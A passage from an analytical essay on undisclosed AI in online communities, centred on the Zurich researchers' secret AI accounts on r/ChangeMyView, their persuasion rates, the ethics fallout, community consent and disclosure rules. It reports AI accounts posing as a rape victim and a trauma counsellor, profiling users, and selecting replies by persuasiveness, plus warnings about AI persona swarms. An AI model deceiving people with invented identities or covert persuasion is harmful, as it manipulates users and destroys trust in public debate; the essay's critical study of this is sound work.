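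A boundary around the servers would not stop AI from drawing readers away. Human page views fell by about 8 per cent, which the Foundation attributed partly to chatbots and search summaries that answer questions without sending people to the site. A company can download the articles once, by an approved method, and answer millions of questions from its copy without using the servers again. But people who never visit Wikipedia are less likely to correct an article or donate.

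## Undisclosed AI in online communities

AI accounts that pose as people can burden an online community with their posts, as crawlers burden it by reading its pages. The best-documented case is an experiment by University of Zurich researchers on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum of almost four million users. Users there post opinions for others to argue against and award a "delta" to replies that convince them. The forum's rules forbid undisclosed bots and undisclosed AI-generated comments.

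From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers joined these debates through AI accounts without telling the post authors, Reddit or the forum's volunteer moderators. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) puts the number of accounts at 34. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 comments. The archive that Reddit later let the moderators release contains 1,532 comments from 33 accounts.

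### How the accounts worked

The researchers withheld their names from *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the unpublished draft that describes their method. A program first discarded posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, then assigned each remaining post at random to one of three conditions:

- Generic: language models saw only the post.
- Personalization: they also received the author's probable gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from up to 100 earlier posts and comments.
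- Community aligned: a model trained on comments that had won deltas wrote in the forum's own style.

The models wrote 16 replies to each post, and another model picked one in a knockout tournament. An account usually posted the winning reply about 15 minutes after the original post.

The researchers said they had read every comment to make sure it was harmless. But the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient treated badly by a foreign hospital, according to the moderators' announcement (CMV Mod Team (2025), in *META*). Jaidka and Ahmed estimated that 42.9 per cent of the archived comments contained first-person claims to some identity or experience. They used a language model to label the comments and checked a sample of the labels. In a prompt quoted in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers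 Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the researchers falsely told the profiling model that the users had given informed consent.

### What the persuasion rates can show

| Who replied | Replies that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalized | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI, community aligned | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2–3% |

The personalized replies did about as well as the generic ones, so personalization, the most intrusive part of the experiment, brought no clear gain. Random assignment makes this comparison fairly trustworthy, because any other bots on the forum should have appeared about equally often in each condition.

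The comparison with human users is weaker. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but excluded those that were later deleted, leaving 478. If the three conditions were equal in size, these posts produced about 70 deltas, a rate of 15 per cent. If every deleted post counted as a failure, the rate would fall to 7 per cent. That is still more than twice the human rate, but it is unclear from the draft whether the human figure also excludes deleted posts.

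Nobody verified which of the other users were human. If 5 per cent of the post authors were bots that gave a delta to every AI reply, the rate among human authors would be about 14 per cent instead of 18. Bots among the supposedly human repliers could instead have made the AI's advantage over people look smaller than it was. If they wrote a tenth of those replies and won deltas 15 per cent of the time, real people won them only about 1.3 per cent of the time.

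The rates also combine the effects of good arguments and false testimony. A reply from a supposed trauma counsellor may have convinced a poster because of the claimed experience, and the draft reports no separate rate for comments without such claims. A delta does not show that the poster still held the new view a week later.

Users never raised the suspicion that the comments came from AI, and the draft treats this as a sign of how well AI can blend in. This is weak evidence, because the forum's rules limit accusations against other users. The moderators had to explain in their announcement that people could discuss the fake accounts there without breaking Rule 3. Reddit had also removed 21 of the 34 accounts by then for breaking its terms of service.

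### The responses

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to apologize publicly, advise against publication and require moderators' permission for such studies in future. They also objected that the researchers had switched from the values-based arguments the ethics committee had approved to personalized ones without asking the committee again.

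The committee had given the team non-binding advice to justify its approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. After the complaint, the university formally warned the lead researcher, but it called the risks minimal and thought blocking publication would be disproportionate.

On 26 April the moderators told the forum about the study. Reddit banned the remaining accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, announced "formal legal demands". Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the researchers then dropped their plans to publish and apologized to the forum's users. The university promised stricter review and coordination with online communities before future experiments.

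Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* asks why Reddit banned the accounts only after the moderators complained. The question is fair for the 13 accounts that were still active. It also points to an imbalance, because unpaid volunteers had to pursue the matter with a university.

### Who was wronged

The people who wrote the posts have the clearest complaint. They asked for honest disagreement, but the researchers profiled some of them and sent many of them invented life stories. The university could be right that most came to little harm, but the draft reports no attempt to find out. Someone who changes his mind about teachers' pay because of a lie may suffer no measurable harm and still have reason to object.

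People who only read the debates could be affected too. One account posed as a victim of statutory rape and described the experience as not especially traumatic, in a thread that real survivors may have read. The researchers had no way of finding readers who never replied. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) compares experiments of this kind with medical trials that deliberately infect healthy volunteers. Doctors who run such trials must keep the infection from spreading, but researchers who post in public cannot control who sees their comments.

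*A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025), a statement by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, also identifies the marginalized groups that the accounts impersonated, and the forum itself, as harmed. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Sara Gilbert, who directs research at a Cornell laboratory that studies online communities, asked whether the forum could still serve its purpose if people who go there to argue with other people no longer trusted that they were arguing with humans.

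Even if users lost this trust only after the announcement, the experiment was responsible, because the announcement only revealed what the researchers had done. A commenter on Retraction Watch's article said the trust was misplaced to begin with, but if users already trusted too much, the experiment made their trust even less justified. Users also share this loss, much as pedestrians share the loss of safe streets, because nobody can keep a forum trustworthy only for themselves.

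A rule that protected only membranes would have permitted all this. Every comment came through the same form any user fills in, so in Critch's terms nothing infiltrated the forum. But the researchers broke a rule about who may use that form and how.

### The case for consent by a community

American medicine has a precedent for consulting a community when researchers can't ask each person. Doctors may test emergency treatments on patients who can't consent, such as people whose hearts have stopped. Federal rules in the eCFR require them to consult representatives of the communities where the trial will take place and where its patients will come from. FDA's *Guidance for Institutional Review Boards, Clinical Investigators, and Sponsors* adds that the public must receive information before the trial starts and after it ends.

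Experts disagree about what this consultation achieves. Michigan State University's *HRPP Manual Section 6-9-E* says that in essence the community "consents". *Use of deferred consent for severely ill children* says consultation is neither consent nor a substitute for it and cannot make an unethical study ethical. According to *Clinical research without consent in adults in the emergency setting*, regulators never clearly defined its purpose. *The ethical value of consulting community members in non-emergency trials* recommends consulting early, while researchers can still change the study or drop the plan to go without individual consent.

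Samia Hurst, a bioethicist in Geneva, thinks that research in a community needs the consent of whoever has authority there, not only consultation (*The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*, Horizons, 2025). The rule began with rural communities, and she applies it to schools and to Reddit's moderators. People interviewed in western Kenya for *A qualitative study using traditional community assemblies to investigate community perspectives* described a similar practice, in which researchers first approach a village elder and then explain the project to a public assembly.

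The emergency rules fit the Zurich experiment badly in one respect, because Reddit's users, unlike an unconscious patient, could have answered a request for consent and were offered no treatment that might benefit them. This difference counts against the researchers, who said they kept silent because disclosure would have made the study unfeasible.

Other studies have combined consent with secrecy. In the experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), participants agreed to take part but did not learn whether they were talking to a person or an AI. For *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, reviewers at a scientific workshop knew that a few submissions came from AI, but not which ones, and could decline to review any that might have come from AI. One objection in the Zurich draft is that people who know they are in an experiment may behave differently.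 This is a real drawback, but the researchers could still have asked the moderators in private. The moderators say they would have refused, but that is not a good reason for not asking them.

### Objections and replies

The moderators are unelected, and their rules may reflect their own views more than those of the users. *Evaluating website resources shared online amongst women with intimate partner violence experiences* reports that a Reddit forum on domestic violence banned the automated collection of its posts for research after its moderation team changed.

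The best reply is that a refusal needs less authority than a permission. If moderators wrongly refuse an experiment, the researchers lose a study they may be able to run elsewhere, but if moderators wrongly permit one, other people bear the risk. Researchers should therefore accept the moderators' refusal, but should not treat their approval as each user's consent. Similarly, a head teacher can keep researchers out of a school but cannot volunteer every pupil. This argument covers experiments that intervene in the debates. It would go too far if applied to researchers using public records to check whether the moderators deleted posts unfairly.

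The forum's community can refuse undisclosed AI even though open membership makes it hard to list who belongs. The rule against undisclosed AI applies to anyone who posts, and Reddit requires its users to follow the rules of each forum they use. By opening Reddit accounts, the researchers took on a duty to follow that rule, and they then broke it.

The announcement drew about 1,500 comments, roughly one for every 2,700 users. Such a small, self-selected group cannot show what most users think, and the silence of the rest is not assent. But the moderators' objection rested on a written rule, not on anyone's silence. Silence would matter more if the moderators had approved the study, because they would then have needed to give notice and let people opt out. A commenter on Retraction Watch's article suggested asking users in advance whether they would accept this general type of deception, without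 telling them when it would happen.

### Coordinated personas

The Zurich accounts rarely worked together. Their 1,532 archived comments were spread over 1,515 threads, so almost every thread had only one of their comments. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about groups of AI accounts that support one another, although the draft warns of such botnets.

Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues described this danger in the journal *Science* in January 2026. They expect "swarms" of AI agents that keep the same identities over time, pursue a shared aim in varied language and adapt to people's responses, with little human supervision. They worry most that a swarm can make a fringe view look like common opinion. Actual cases are harder to confirm. In August 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University published an account of leaked documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy. They believe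 the documents describe a system for running lifelike AI personas. GoLaxy denied building a network of bots.

Fake agreement also threatens the procedures a community could use to give consent. Suppose 300 people vote on whether to allow an experiment, with 180 against and 120 in favour. Sixty-one fake accounts voting in favour would reverse the result, and nobody could detect the fraud by reading the votes one at a time.

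### Disclosure rules

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, well after the experiment ended. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market until February 2027 to meet a separate duty to mark generated content in a machine-readable form, but it proposed no delay for the duty to inform people.

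The same article requires disclosure of AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, but exempts text that a person has reviewed and someone takes editorial responsibility for. The Zurich team might have tried to use that exemption, since it read every comment, but the exemption does not cover the separate duty to tell people when they are dealing directly with AI. Article 5 bans some purposefully manipulative systems, but only if they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to, which would be hard to show for a changed opinion about teachers' pay. California's law on bots is narrower and covers deception meant to sell something or influence a vote in an election.

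Sen and colleagues report that X permits some automation, while Facebook and Yik Yak strictly forbid it. On r/ChangeMyView, the main distinction is between labelled and unlabelled bots, because the forum has long relied on an openly automated account, DeltaBot, to record its deltas. In May 2025, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said the company would use outside services to check that users are human without learning their names.

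A label would have made most of the Zurich personas unbelievable, since a bot labelled as one cannot credibly claim to have survived a rape. Jaidka and Ahmed nevertheless consider disclosure insufficient and want independent audits of how AI systems make themselves credible. They found references to outside sources in about three quarters of the comments, and a labelled bot could still overwhelm readers with such references. Labels also do not limit the number of bots. A thousand labelled bots could crowd people out of a debate without deceiving anyone, so a forum may also need to cap their number.

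### Which tests a forum passes

An online forum passes the test of extent as a place but not as a group of people. Readers can check whether a comment appears on r/ChangeMyView, but nobody can say exactly who belongs to the community. As with Ostrom's pastures, the resource and its users have separate boundaries, and one can be clear when the other is not.

The forum partly maintains itself. Its moderators delete comments and ban people who break the rules, but they depend on Reddit for the servers and most ways of detecting fake accounts.

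Moderators can decide the forum's rules and how it responds to requests from researchers. The users as a whole have no comparable way to make decisions, unlike Wikipedia's editors, so the forum passes the test of decision only for matters that the moderators control. It also passes the last test only in part, because the moderators can object on the forum's behalf and admit researchers to it, but cannot consent to manipulation for the people who would be subjected to it. Reddit can also replace the moderators, as it did on some forums during a protest in 2023.
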